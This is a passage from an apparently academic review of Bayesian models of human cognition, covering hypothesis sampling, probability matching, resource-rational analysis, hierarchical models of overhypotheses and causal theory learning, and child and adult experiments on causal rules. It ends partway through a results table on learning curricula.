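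When an approximation works well in practice, it does so because the problems it is applied to have some helpful structure. Kwisthout and colleagues want modellers to state what that structure is; they do not conclude that people cannot be Bayesian. For example, finding the most probable explanation becomes tractable if the network of dependencies between variables is close enough to a tree. Modellers would need to show that people's everyday problems have such a structure, and an experiment with a handful of hypotheses cannot show this.

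Vul and colleagues accept that producing one exact sample may take a long and probably slow calculation. If so, it makes even more sense to draw only a few. But a person may then go through hundreds of hypotheses to get the one she answers from, as the random search in the Rational Rules model does. We can therefore infer very little from the cost-benefit argument about how many hypotheses she considers before answering.

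If a person stops the search early, the sample is not an exact draw from the posterior, and formulas for accuracy that assume exact samples no longer apply. Suppose that one of two possible answers has a posterior probability of 0.9, but a short search that starts in the wrong place finds it only 40% of the time. Deciding from one such sample gives an accuracy of 0.42. Taking the majority of three lowers it to 0.38, because extra samples help only when the search finds the more probable answer more than half the time.

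### Is probability matching rational?

*Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences* (Eberhardt and Danks, 2011) raises a different objection. It discusses an experiment in which children heard about a deer that got itchy spots every morning, always after running through cattails and doing one other thing that changed from day to day. In a second story, the recurring event was feeling scared. The researchers compared the proportion of children who chose each cause with the model's posterior probability for that cause. But if every child had this posterior and chose the most probable cause, all the children should have given the same answer.

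Eberhardt and Danks conclude that the following four claims cannot all be true:

1. People learn and infer in a Bayesian way.
2. People choose the option with the highest expected value, given their beliefs.
3. Experiments succeed in giving participants the same priors and the same interest in each answer.
4. The spread of participants' answers matches the model's posterior.

Many Bayesians would give up the second claim and say that each person matches probabilities. Eberhardt and Danks reply that matching is irrational by ordinary standards. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, always betting on heads wins 70% of bets, whereas matching, which means betting on heads 70% of the time, wins 58%. If Bayesian models are attractive because they explain behaviour as rational, adding an irrational way of choosing makes them much less attractive.

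They considered several ways to reconcile matching with rational choice. Matching can be the best strategy when animals compete for food, because an animal that always goes to the richer site will find others there. But this does not apply to children's answers, because one child's knowing the true answer does not stop another from knowing it. Another possibility is that people choose the best option but differ slightly in their beliefs or preferences. In the models of such variation they examined, the most common answer matches the peak of the posterior, but the full distribution of answers does not equal the posterior. Variation that follows the Gumbel distribution described earlier would make the two exactly equal, but this explanation would still have to meet Eberhardt and Danks's demand for independent evidence that people vary in the required way.

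The cost-benefit analysis gives a more direct reply. A person who bets on the coin from one sample per toss also wins 58% of the time, but she may place more bets in an hour than someone who works out the odds first. Because she draws only one hypothesis, she never sees the probabilities and cannot pick the largest. This answers the complaint that it would be strange for people to manage the hard Bayesian calculation and then fail at the easy step of picking the largest probability.

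This defence depends entirely on sampling taking little time or effort. Icard (2019) explains in *Why Be Random?* that the expected value of choosing randomly between options is a weighted average of their values, so it cannot exceed the value of the best option. Randomness can provably help an agent with limited memory, but it is at best harmless for any other agent. In the coin example, a person who has already seen a thousand tosses gains nothing by continuing to match. Crupi and Calzavarini (2023) reviewed this and other objections and tentatively concluded that researchers can still coherently pursue a suitably modified version of Bayesian cognitive science.

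### The rational use of limited resources

Later work broadened the question from how many samples to draw to which mental strategy to use. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, build on bounded optimality, an idea from artificial intelligence. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Applied to people, this means looking for the strategy that achieves the most with the time, memory and processing speed they have. Drawing one or a few posterior samples may be that strategy, but the modeller has to compare it with others.

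Vul and colleagues compared samplers only with one another. In *Toward Boundedly Rational Analysis*, Icard (2014) simulated some alternatives to sampling. In a category task with three features, an agent that only counted how often features had occurred was right 65.4% of the time after seeing 30 objects. A particle filter with ten particles scored 66.2%, and one with five scored 64.2%. Given the extra computation needed to maintain the particles, simple counting might well be the best policy. After only three objects, the particle filter had a clearer advantage, 60.8% to 56.1%. The Bayesian approach is more useful when data are scarce or the next problem is unpredictable.

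Icard also questioned the idea of a single best number of samples. Simulated agents made decisions with outcomes worth up to 100 points and lost points for each sample they drew. This penalty varied between decisions and averaged 1.5 points per sample. Agents that always drew one sample averaged 65.6 points, and the best fixed numbers, two and three, averaged 67.4. An agent that first checked the penalty, and drew between 1 and 15 samples accordingly, averaged 68.5, even though it lost as many points for checking as for drawing one extra sample. If people can judge roughly how much thought a problem deserves, "one and done" describes what they should do only when the penalty for thinking is high.

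Which hypotheses people should sample also depends on the consequences of mistakes. Sampling from the posterior works well when all mistakes are equally bad, but poorly when a rare outcome is disastrous. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu use Russian roulette as an example in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. A player who imagines one outcome has a five in six chance of imagining that she survives. To refuse the game 99.99% of the time, she would need to imagine 51 outcomes. She would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of imagining a disaster with a probability of one in a million.

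Their solution is for people to sample important outcomes more often than their probabilities warrant, and then partly correct for having done so. To estimate the value of an action as precisely as possible from a few samples, a person should imagine each outcome o with a frequency proportional to

P(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where u(o) is the value of the outcome and ū is the average value of the action. For any gamble with two outcomes, this makes the two equally frequent in her imagination. The roulette player then thinks of the bullet half the time, and the chance of missing it in ten samples falls from 16% to 0.1%. When she adds up her samples, she gives less weight to the outcomes she has over-sampled.

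A decision-maker cannot know the average ū in advance, because she is trying to estimate it. Lieder and colleagues suggest that she uses a reference point from past experience, and that extreme events leave stronger memories, so they come to mind more often without any calculation. In their data, the more extreme people considered an event, the more they overestimated its frequency.

On this account, when some outcomes matter more than others, hypotheses do not come to mind in proportion to their posterior probability. A person who thinks first of a rare disease may be sampling sensibly, even though her choice would be a mistake under the original form of hypothesis sampling. Category experiments rarely reveal the difference because every wrong answer carries the same penalty.

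The broader approach also gives modellers more freedom, because they can make many strategies look optimal by choosing suitable costs, much as earlier modellers could fit many judgments by choosing a suitable prior. Experimenters can reduce this freedom by changing the costs directly, for example by giving people less time to answer, as in the experiments on everyday scenes. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, argues that it is too narrow to assume that people with limited resources approximate the ideal solution, since other kinds of strategy might serve them better.

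## Simulations of learning at several levels of abstraction

Someone who expects diseases to cause symptoms, and not the other way round, can ignore most conceivable explanations of a cough. This expectation is an abstract hypothesis, also called an overhypothesis.

Every successful learner needs some expectations of this sort. *The acquisition of inductive constraints* (Kemp, 2008) cites a theorem that no learning method does better than random guessing on average across all conceivable problems. The dispute is over where the expectations come from. If a learner needs them before she can learn anything, it seems they must be innate. Researchers can test how much a learner could acquire from experience by using hierarchical Bayesian models, which learn abstract and specific hypotheses together.

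### Bags of marbles

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced overhypotheses with an example about bags of marbles. In a simple version, a learner considers two abstract hypotheses about a stack of large bags. Either each bag holds marbles of a single colour, with black bags and white bags equally common, or every bag holds an even mix of black and white.

Suppose a learner draws four marbles from each of three bags and gets four black, four white and four black. If each bag holds only one colour, the probability of the four draws from a bag is 1/2, because the first marble is equally likely to be black or white and the other three must match it. If every bag is an even mix, the probability is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. The draws from each bag therefore favour the single-colour hypothesis by 8 to 1, and the draws from all three favour it by 8³, or 512, to 1.

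She then draws one black marble from a fourth bag. Both hypotheses gave this draw a probability of 1/2, so the odds stay at 512 to 1. With equal priors, the probability that the next marble from this bag is also black is

512/513 × 1 + 1/513 × 1/2 ≈ 0.999

Without the first three bags, the prediction would have been 0.75. Those bags provide no direct evidence about the fourth, so they affect the prediction only through the abstract hypothesis.

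Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, replaced the two abstract hypotheses with a continuous range. In their model, β is the proportion of black marbles across the whole stack. A second quantity, α, is small if each bag is nearly uniform and large if each bag resembles the overall mixture. When k of the n marbles drawn from a bag are black, the probability that the next is black is

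(k + αβ) / (n + α)

If β = 1/2 and the first marble drawn from a bag is black, the next one is black with probability 0.95 when α is 0.1, 0.75 when α is 1, and 0.50 when α is 100. The learner doesn't know α or β, so she starts with a prior over both and updates it using all the bags.

Given ten all-black bags, ten all-white bags and one black marble from a new bag, the model predicts that 99% of the new bag is black. A version with α and β fixed at their prior averages predicts 75%, whatever the earlier bags contained. If the earlier bags had each contained between 10% and 40% black marbles, the full model would predict that the new bag is mostly white, despite the black marble.

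This model needs a prior over α, which seems to move the problem of choosing a prior up a level. Kemp and colleagues suggest adding levels until the top one is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate. They set the top level of their own model by hand and report that its exact value hardly affects the qualitative predictions. They also present hierarchical models as an answer to the complaint that Bayesians choose whichever prior fits the data. This answers the complaint only in part, because the model learns how uniform bags tend to be, but the researchers decided in advance that it would learn about uniformity.

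The model also predicts that a teacher who can show only 64 marbles from single-colour bags will best convey that bags are uniform by drawing two from each of 32 bags. One marble per bag would provide no evidence about uniformity. The second marble from a bag tests uniformity, but each later one is less informative because the learner already expects it to match.

Which level the model learns faster depends on the data. After 32 draws from each of two single-colour bags, it is more certain about those two bags than about bags in general. After two draws from each of 32 bags, 22 of which gave two different colours, it is fairly certain that bags in general are mixed but uncertain about any particular bag. Kemp and colleagues contrast this with theories in which children must learn some specific categories securely before they can generalise about categories.

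An extended version of the model groups categories into broader kinds, each with its own α and β. Given two examples of each of four categories, it learned that solid objects in the same category share a shape and that non-solid substances in the same category share a material. It was not given the number of kinds.

### A theory of causality

Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning a Theory of Causality*, applied the same approach to far more general knowledge. Adults understand that acting on something is different from observing it. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one. The push is an intervention, which means that nothing in the system causes it and it directly affects only one thing. Many researchers had assumed that people are born understanding the difference between acting and observing. Goodman and colleagues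 asked whether an ideal learner could acquire this understanding from events alone.

They expressed the possible theories in a logical language with the terms "for all", "there exists", "there exists at most one", "not", "and", "or" and "if". In this language R(x, y) means that x directly causes y. The language also has a blank label, A, which starts with no meaning, and two observable features of variables. A feature might be useful, such as the feeling of having done something oneself, or useless, such as "happened in the morning". One law, for example, is

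∀x ∀y A(x) → ¬R(y, x)

which means that if x is an A, nothing causes x. Goodman and colleagues used 11 laws.

| Law | Meaning | In the correct theory? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing causes an A | Yes |
| 2 | An A directly affects at most one variable | Yes |
| 3 | Anything with feature 1 is an A | Yes, if feature 1 marks interventions |
| 4 | Anything with feature 2 is an A | Only if feature 2 marks interventions |
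| 5 | Every two variables have a direct causal link | No |
| 6 | Nothing causes anything | No |
| 7 | Every variable directly affects at most one other | No |
| 8 | Every variable has at most one direct cause | No |
| 9 | If x causes y and y causes z, then x directly causes z | No |
| 10 | An A affects nothing | No |
| 11 | Every variable has at most one direct cause that is not an A | No |

Laws 1 and 2 together turn the blank label into the concept of an intervention. A theory is any consistent combination of up to five laws. Of the 1,024 possible combinations, 333 contradict themselves (for instance, laws 5 and 6 can't both be true), which leaves 691 theories.

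Particular causal systems are one level below the theories. Each system has four variables, so it has 543 possible structures. A theory limits which of these structures a system can have. Suppose the learner has the correct theory and feature 1 marks one of the four variables. The other three can be connected in 25 ways, and the marked variable can affect one of them or none, so only 4 × 25 = 100 structures remain.

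The learner calculates the posterior of a theory T from the data D₁, D₂ and so on for all the systems:

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × Π [Σ P(Dₛ | R) × P(A, R | T)]

The product is over systems, and the sum within each system is over the 543 structures R and the 16 ways of choosing which variables are A. Each theory assigns equal probability to every combination it allows, so a restrictive theory gains weight over more permissive ones with each system it fits, as under the size principle. All 691 theories had equal priors.

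The main simulation had 50 systems, each with one intervention. Feature 1 marked the intervention perfectly, and feature 2 was irrelevant. Goodman and colleagues generated structures that obeyed the correct theory, then generated trials in which each variable either occurred or did not. In most of the 100 runs, the learner identified the correct theory with fewer than 30 trials per system. By about 60 trials per system, it identified the specific structures as well as a learner that had the correct theory from the start.

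### The blessing of abstraction

The learner usually identified the theory before most of the 50 structures. Goodman and colleagues call this the "blessing of abstraction". There were more theories to choose from than structures, and the equal priors gave the correct theory no advantage, so neither a smaller set of options nor a favorable prior explains the result.

This happens because evidence from every system bears on the theory, while the evidence for a structure comes mainly from its own system. If each of the 50 systems favoured the correct theory over a rival by only 1.2 to 1, together they would favour it by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100 to 1. The learner therefore acquires the theory early in the history of each system, but only after a lot of experience in total, since thirty trials per system give 1,500 trials that bear on the theory.

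Goodman and colleagues confirmed this by dividing the same number of trials among different numbers of systems. Learning was very slow with five systems, but with 500 the learner had caught up with the other conditions after three trials per system. They suggest that infants might learn about causality remarkably early because almost every experience provides evidence about it. If so, an ability that appears early in life is weak evidence of innate knowledge. But the simulation made the task easier by including the correct theory on the list, telling the learner which events belonged to which system, and having it assume from the start that causation has a direction and never runs in a circle.

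Learning was extremely slow when neither perceptual feature marked interventions. This is because laws 1 and 2 are true of every structure if no variable is an A, so they exclude nothing until another law ties A to something observable. But two features that each marked a different quarter of the interventions worked almost as well as one that marked them all.

Infants might get such cues from a sense of their own actions or from an ability to recognise other agents. Goodman and colleagues call this position "minimal nativism", the view that people are born with a powerful way of learning, a rich language for theories and some simple perceptual cues, but not necessarily with a concept of cause. The simulation shows that these resources could be sufficient. It is not evidence that infants have them, and assuming a language that can express all 11 laws is a strong assumption.

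### When specific knowledge comes first

In 2017 Samuel Gershman analysed when the blessing of abstraction fails. Pooling evidence helps only if the specific cases cluster closely around the abstract hypothesis. If they are widely scattered, many cases provide little more information about the general pattern than a few would. The data are also more informative about specific facts than about the general pattern, because less randomness separates those facts from the observations.

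A standard statistical example shows both effects. A learner weighs n apples from each of m orchards. Apples from the same orchard vary with a standard deviation of σ, and the orchards' true averages vary around an overall average with a standard deviation of τ. The typical errors of her estimates are

one orchard's average: √(σ²/n)

overall average: √[(τ² + σ²/n)/m]

With ten orchards, four apples from each and σ = 10 grams, she knows each orchard's average to within about 5 grams. If τ is 5 grams, she knows the overall average to within 2.2 grams, so her abstract knowledge is more precise. If τ is 30 grams, her error for the overall average is 9.6 grams, so her specific knowledge is more precise. Sampling more apples per orchard also favors the specific knowledge. With 100 apples from each orchard and τ at 5 grams, her error is 1.0 grams for each orchard's average and 1.6 grams for the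 overall average.

Gershman also ran an experiment in which changing the amount of scatter changed how quickly people acquired abstract knowledge. The causality simulation was a favourable case, because all 50 systems obeyed the same laws without exception. If causal systems in the real world obeyed those laws only loosely, the general theory might be learned later.

### Narrowing a prior and steering a search

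Goodman and colleagues kept the problem in the causality simulation small enough for a computer to list every theory and structure and calculate the posterior exactly, so the learner never had to think of a theory. The simulation therefore shows that an abstract hypothesis can narrow a prior by shifting weight towards some specific hypotheses, so that a learner needs fewer data to identify the right one. It does not show that an abstract hypothesis can guide a search, where it would affect which specific hypotheses come to mind, and in what order, and so reduce the number of attempts a learner needs to find a good one.

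In this simulation, the abstract level reduced the data the learner needed but increased the computation. Without theories, the learner has 543 structures to consider for each system, whereas with them it has 691 × 543 × 16, or about six million, combinations of theory, structure and choice of interventions. That trade-off is wrong for a person who can think of only a few hypotheses.

The two kinds of help also have different effects on behaviour. Suppose someone playing the number game expects an arithmetical rule. If her expectation narrows her prior, she will favour such rules over ranges of numbers however long she thinks. If it only steers her search, she will think of arithmetical rules sooner, but with enough time she will reach the same conclusion as someone who began with ranges. An experiment that measures only her final answers could easily fail to distinguish the two effects.

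Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that simple methods of learning become very inefficient when knowledge is complex.

### Finding a theory by random changes

Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought*, modelled a learner who does have to search. In one example, a child finds that some metal objects pull or push each other. The objects look identical, but some are magnets, some are magnetic without being magnets, and others are neither. Magnets interact with one another and with the merely magnetic objects, but the merely magnetic objects do not interact with each other. The child must discover the laws and the concepts together, because a magnet can be identified only by the laws it obeys.

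The simulated learner holds one theory at a time and repeats these steps:

1. Change a randomly chosen part of the theory, for example by adding a law, deleting one or replacing a term. A new law may contain blank labels, as in "x interacts with y if x is an f and y is a g".
2. Work out which objects the labels best apply to, reconsidering one object at a time.
3. Compare the new theory with the old one by how well it explains the data and how simple it is. Adopt it if it is better. If it is worse, adopt it only occasionally, and more rarely as the search goes on.

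Ullman and colleagues compare the growing caution in step 3 to child development, since young children seem to adopt and drop theories more freely than older children do.

In the magnetism task, the learner received every fact about the interactions among ten objects. Out of 70 runs of 1,600 steps, 50 ended with the correct theory or an equivalent one, and the rest found part of it. Most often, the learner began with a single class of interacting objects and later divided it into magnets and merely magnetic objects. The single-class theory wrongly predicts that merely magnetic objects interact with each other, which produces one wrong prediction when there are two such objects and ten when there are five. In simulations with more of these objects, the learner adopted the full theory more often.

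In a second task, the learner had to discover that category membership passes up a chain (a canary is a bird and a bird is an animal, so a canary is an animal) and that properties pass down it (birds have wings, so canaries do). It found both laws in 52 of 60 runs of 1,300 steps, and one law in the other eight. Ullman and colleagues call this a version of the blessing of abstraction. The comparison is loose because they gave the learner all the specific facts at the start, so the result does not show that it learned the laws before the facts.

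Individual runs improved in sudden jumps, much as individual animals do. Sudden learning is not a reliable sign that a learner holds one theory at a time, because the ideal learner in the causality simulation also acquired its laws abruptly in most runs, although it weighed all 691 theories throughout. Improvement without new data is a better sign, because a searching learner can improve by thinking longer about facts it already has, while an ideal learner's weights change only when more data arrive.

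The 2012 model does contain abstract hypotheses that guide a search. Ullman and colleagues gave the learner templates for laws, such as "x is related to y if x is related to some z and z is related to y". Both laws about categories fit this template. A learner that draws new laws from templates tries fewer useless ones, and they found the templates crucial for learning in a reasonable time.

However, the templates also narrow the prior, because the same grammar determines how probable a law is and how often the learner proposes it. A simulation could separate the two effects by holding the prior fixed and changing only the proposals. The rule for accepting a new theory T′ in place of T makes this possible. Without the growing caution, the learner accepts it with a probability equal to the following quantity, or with certainty if the quantity exceeds 1:

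[P(T′ | D) / P(T | D)] × [Q(T | T′) / Q(T′ | T)]

Here Q(T′ | T) is the chance of proposing T′ when the current theory is T. The second factor compensates for theories that the learner proposes unusually often. Better proposals therefore speed up the search without changing the share of time the learner spends on each theory in the long run.

The researchers supplied the templates, so the simulation doesn't show that a learner could acquire them. Ullman and colleagues suggest that a learner could do so by taking a law that has proved useful, removing its specific terms, and keeping its form for use elsewhere.

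Ullman and colleagues' learner holds one theory at a time, but a run in the magnetism task includes up to 1,600 proposed theories. For a theory with two labels, the learner must also search among the 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to apply the labels to ten objects. Ullman and colleagues base this limit of one theory on the intuition that children actively consider no more than a handful at a time. The simulation shows that a learner with this limit can succeed, given enough time.

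### The claims of *How to Grow a Mind*

In *How to Grow a Mind*, Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues (2011) used simulations like these to argue for a new account of where abstract knowledge comes from. They contrast it with two other views, that abstract concepts are present at birth or that people build them slowly from associations. They write that only hierarchical Bayesian models seem suited to explaining how people can learn abstract knowledge from experience, yet early enough for it to guide more specific learning.

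One of their examples is a simulation by Vikash Mansinghka and others with six diseases and ten symptoms. From patients' records, the model learned to group the 16 conditions into two classes, with causal links running from one class to the other. Records from 20 patients were enough to learn this, but not to learn which disease caused which symptom. With 80 patients, the model recovered the individual links almost perfectly. A model without the abstract level still inferred false links from 80 patients, and needed around 1,000 to recover the whole network.

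Another model, by Kemp and Tenenbaum, learned which form of structure suits a domain. It arranged animals in a tree, US Supreme Court judges along a line from left to right, and colours in a ring. Kemp and Tenenbaum had supplied the rules for generating each form, so the model chose among existing forms rather than inventing them.

These results support the claim that a learner can acquire abstract knowledge quickly, but the claim that only hierarchical Bayesian models can explain this is less secure. Kemp and colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that neural networks could learn to expect objects in a category to share a shape and substances in a category to share a material. Their narrower objection was that such networks do not extend naturally to structured knowledge such as trees and logical laws.

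Tenenbaum and colleagues conclude from the causality simulation that even the most abstract concepts may in principle be learnable. They leave open whether children learn them this way, and whether the argument extends to concepts such as "agent" and "object". On mental processes, they note that random sampling can in principle handle richly structured models but is very slow, and that it is unclear how to constrain learning when the language for theories is so flexible.

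In their medical example, abstract knowledge can greatly narrow the prior. There are roughly 10⁴⁶ possible causal networks over 16 variables, about 10²³ if links run only from diseases to symptoms, and about 10¹⁸ if the learner also knows which variables are diseases. Even 10¹⁸ is far too many for a person to go through. But the same knowledge could also organise the learner's search, because she could work out the causes of each symptom separately. Six diseases form 64 possible sets of causes, so for ten symptoms she would have 640 sets to compare. Only evidence about how people search can show whether they use abstract knowledge in this way.

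## Experiments on whether abstract hypotheses guide people

If people use abstract hypotheses, what they learn about one set of objects should change how they interpret evidence about another set. Experiments have found this transfer in infants, children and adults, but its mechanism is harder to establish. General knowledge could make some specific hypotheses more probable or make them come to mind sooner, and people could give the same answer in either case.

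### Infants and boxes of objects

Dewar and Xu (2010), in *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge*, adapted Nelson Goodman's bags-of-marbles example into an experiment for nine-month-olds. An experimenter closed her eyes, drew four objects of the same shape but different colours from a box, and put them in a clear container on its front. She did the same with two more boxes, each holding objects of a different shape. From a fourth box she drew an object of a new shape, such as a star, and then either a second star or an object of another shape. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so the researchers timed how long they looked.

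In the first experiment, half of the 48 infants saw both objects come from the fourth box. They looked at mismatched pairs for 14.3 seconds on average and at matching pairs for 11.3. For the other half, the experimenter took the odd object from the first box, which had already produced objects of that shape. The final display was the same, but it no longer broke the pattern, and these infants looked about equally long at both kinds of pair (10.3 and 11.1 seconds). A second experiment with 40 infants swapped the roles of colour and shape and gave similar results.

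To check whether infants simply expect any two objects from one box to match, Dewar and Xu showed 24 other infants draws from the fourth box only. With shapes, these infants if anything looked longer at the matching pair, the reverse of the first experiment. With colours they showed no preference, but this result did not differ significantly from the second experiment's (p = 0.12), so the control for colour is weaker.

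The odd object always resembled those from the first box, so the infants may instead have learned only that spheres come from that box and been surprised to see one come out of the fourth. An odd object unlike anything in the earlier boxes would test this. Even if the infants did form a general expectation about boxes, a better prior is enough to explain their behaviour. The ideal learner in the marbles example forms the same expectation without needing to search for hypotheses.

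### Whether causes act alone or together

Causal rules allow a more demanding test, because the same evidence can point to different objects under different rules. Christopher Lucas and Thomas Griffiths ran such a test with adults in *Learning the form of causal relationships using hierarchical Bayesian models* (2010). Participants watched a machine that sometimes lit up and played music, and had to work out which objects were "blickets". One blicket is enough to turn the machine on under a disjunctive rule, but two are needed under a conjunctive rule.

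Lucas's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Acquired Abstract knowledge in causal induction*, lists the events that people saw. A plus sign means the machine turned on.

| Stage | Events |
|---|---|
| Conjunctive training | A−, B−, C−, AB−, AC+, BC− |
| Disjunctive training | A+, B−, C−, AB+, AC+, BC− |
| Test, the same for everyone | D−, D−, D−, E−, DF+, DF+ |

If one blicket is enough to activate the machine, F must be a blicket and D and E are not. If the machine needs two, D and F are both blickets, and E might be one too, since nobody has tried it with another object. Adults who had conjunctive training were more likely to judge that D and F were both blickets, even though training and test had no objects in common. A learner who treats each set of objects as a separate problem would give the same answers after either kind of training. A hierarchical Bayesian model predicted people's judgments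 better than several alternatives.

### Children learn the unusual rule more readily

In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues gave the task to 32 four-year-olds and 138 undergraduates. After conjunctive training, the children called D a blicket about 66% of the time and the adults 24%. After disjunctive training, the children did so 19% of the time and the adults 7%.

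A second experiment, with 74 children (mostly four and five years old) and 82 adults, addressed simpler explanations. The children might have chosen D because they had seen it on the machine when the machine was on. Lucas and colleagues therefore added a test event so that the machine turned on in half of the events with D and half of those with E. They also gave one group no training, showed the other groups two sets of training events, and asked everyone which objects they would use to turn the machine on.

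| Training | Participants | Called D a blicket | Called E a blicket | Called F a blicket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | Children | 92% | 68% | 88% |
| Conjunctive | Adults | 25% | 11% | 71% |
| Disjunctive | Children | 32% | 28% | 80% |
| Disjunctive | Adults | 11% | 11% | 82% |

Without any training, 42% of children called D a blicket, so the conjunctive answer was not simply their default. After conjunctive training, 21 of 25 children chose to put several objects on the machine, while 18 of 28 adults chose only one, so the two groups did not merely understand the word "blicket" differently. After disjunctive training, no child chose more than one object.

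A third experiment replaced the machine with flowers that made a toy bear sneeze, in case adults had special expectations about machines. None of the 27 adults picked the flower corresponding to D, even though their training had been conjunctive. Wente et al. (2017) cite studies from several other laboratories in which preschoolers also made abstract inferences about causes.

The model behind these studies describes a causal rule with two numbers. If n blickets are on the machine, it turns on with probability

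P(on | n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(n − b)))

The value of b determines how many blickets it takes to activate the machine, and g determines how reliable the machine is. When g is large, b = 0.5 gives the disjunctive rule and b = 1.5 gives the conjunctive one. The prior that best fitted the adults' answers had an average b of 0.2 and a variance of 0.05. For the children, the average was 1.2 and the variance was 1.9, so the children seemed open to a much wider range of rules than the adults.

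Lucas and colleagues chose these priors to fit the answers, so the fit shows only that a difference in priors could explain the results. They offer a second explanation, in which children and adults have the same priors but children move between hypotheses more freely. The simulated theory learners described earlier similarly became more cautious as their search went on. The two explanations make almost identical predictions here, and Lucas and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish them.

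### Disbelieving a rule or never thinking of it

Adults can also explain the conjunctive events away by assuming the machine is unreliable. Suppose a single blicket turns it on only half the time, and each object is equally likely to be a blicket or not. One set of conjunctive training events then favours the conjunctive rule over this unreliable disjunctive rule by only about 3 to 1. Two sets favour it by about 9 to 1, so an adult who started at 20 to 1 against the conjunctive rule would still think it less likely than the disjunctive one. A strong prior would therefore be enough to explain the adults' failure.

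Adults may also never think of the conjunctive rule. Rett, Bonawitz and colleagues tested both explanations in *I Never Even Considered That!* They varied what adults learned about the reliability of the events in one experiment and the physical design of the system in another. They concluded that adults' expectation of unreliable causes may not be the whole explanation, and that adults fail to generate the conjunctive hypothesis. Of the studies on causal rules, this one bears most directly on how people search for hypotheses. The evidence is still tentative, because changing the design could make a conjunctive rule seem more probable as well as easier to think of.

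If Rett and colleagues are right, young children may have an advantage because they think of more kinds of rules. This would fit the finding that children stated more varied rules in Zendo.

### Choosing tests that reveal the general rule

In these experiments, the experimenter chose the evidence. Jiang and Lucas (2024), in *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships*, let people test whatever combinations of blocks they liked. They proposed that people

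1. consider many possible forms of causal rule;
2. carry what they learn about the form from one machine to the next;
3. give up some information about which blocks are blickets in order to learn about the form.

The third proposal assumes that the best test depends on what a person wants to learn. Suppose there are two blocks, each equally likely to be a blicket or not, and a reliable machine that is equally likely to be disjunctive or conjunctive. The expected information gain, or how much a test should reduce uncertainty on average, is as follows:

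| Test | Information about the form | Information about which blocks are blickets |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Both blocks | 0.19 bits | 0.50 bits |

Someone who cares mainly about the blocks should test both together, and someone who cares mainly about the form should test one. In Jiang and Lucas's model, the value of a test is

w × (information about the form) + (1 − w) × (information about the blocks)

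after rescaling both kinds of information to run from 0 to 1. The weight w measures how much a person cares about the general form.

In the first experiment, 212 participants trained on one or two machines and then had 45 seconds to test nine blocks on a new one. Those who had trained on conjunctive machines put more blocks on the new machine in their very first test, before they had any evidence about it (p < 0.001). This is good evidence of transfer, but transfer did not always help people find the blickets. When the new machine was disjunctive, people with matching training were somewhat more accurate. The difference was just short of significance in the full sample and significant among the 181 people who made at least nine tests. When the new machine was conjunctive, matching training made no reliable difference. Jiang and Lucas suspected that the task was too hard, and a benefit appeared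 when they reduced the number of blocks to six.

That second experiment had 250 participants, who trained on one of six kinds of machine. Some of these machines needed three blickets, and some were unreliable. Everyone then ran 20 tests on a conjunctive machine, choosing each time from 64 combinations of blocks. Jiang and Lucas removed one proposal at a time from their model and calculated the average probability that each version assigned to the tests people chose.

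| Version of the model | What it assumes | Average probability of people's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | All three proposals | 0.055 |
| No transfer | People start afresh with each machine | 0.059 |
| Blocks only | People value only information about the blocks | 0.018 |
| One form | People assume that one blicket is always enough | 0.018 |
| Random choice | People choose any combination | 0.016 |

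The first and third proposals were well supported, since removing either one made the model barely better than random choice. Removing transfer slightly improved the model. However, when Jiang and Lucas fitted each person separately, the full model was best for the largest group and the version without transfer came second. One of these two versions best described 184 of the 250 people. Jiang and Lucas suggest that the version without transfer did well on average because its prior is more spread out, which makes it roughly compatible with many strategies. Some people may also have treated the training machine as a special case. It seems that only some people transfer what they learned.

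The evidence that people give up short-term learning is less clear than the table suggests. Among people whom the full model described best, 82% of the fitted weights were above 0.5, meaning that information about the form counted for more than information about the blocks. But these tests came from the last machine, so learning the form could not help people with a later one. People also needed to know the form to find the blickets on that machine, so they could have sought it only for that reason.

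All of these results can be explained without assuming that people search only a few hypotheses. The model assigns probabilities to all 25,600 combinations of 400 possible forms and 64 possible sets of blickets. Jiang and Lucas chose a simple task in which people might approximate this calculation, and they do not claim that people could do so in general.

There is some evidence that abstraction saves memory. In three experiments, Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Constructing causal stories*) found that people misremembered details that had not mattered to their goal, and became uncertain about new situations in which those details did matter. An ideal learner could keep every detail, so these errors suggest that memory is limited. Shin and colleagues note that their tasks show the drawbacks of abstraction more directly than its benefits, such as faster learning or better transfer.

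### Building a complex rule from a simpler one

Bonan Zhao, Christopher Lucas and Neil Bramley looked for a benefit in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*. Bootstrapping here means using a concept one has already learned as a building block for a more complex one. In four experiments with 570 people, a "magic egg" with stripes and spots touched a stick and changed its number of segments. In half of the experiments, the rule was

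new length = stripes × old length − spots

An egg with two stripes and one spot would turn a three-segment stick into a five-segment stick. The other experiments swapped the roles of stripes and spots.

People saw three examples, wrote down their guess about the rule, and predicted eight new cases. They then did the same with three more examples. The examples came in one of four sequences, which the researchers called curricula. The table describes the sequences for the rule above and gives the results after all six examples. Random guessing would get about 6% of predictions right.

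| Curriculum | First three examples | Last three examples | Stated the true rule | Predictions that matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Stripes only | Stripes and spots | 38% | 45% |
| Deconstruct | Stripes and spots | Stripes only | 6% | 23% |
| Combine (first two experiments) | Stripes only | One stripe, varying spots | 25% | 42% |
| Combine (last two experiments) | Stripes only | One stripe, varying spots | 25% | 44% |
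| Flip | One stripe, varying spots | Stripes only | 9% | 35% |

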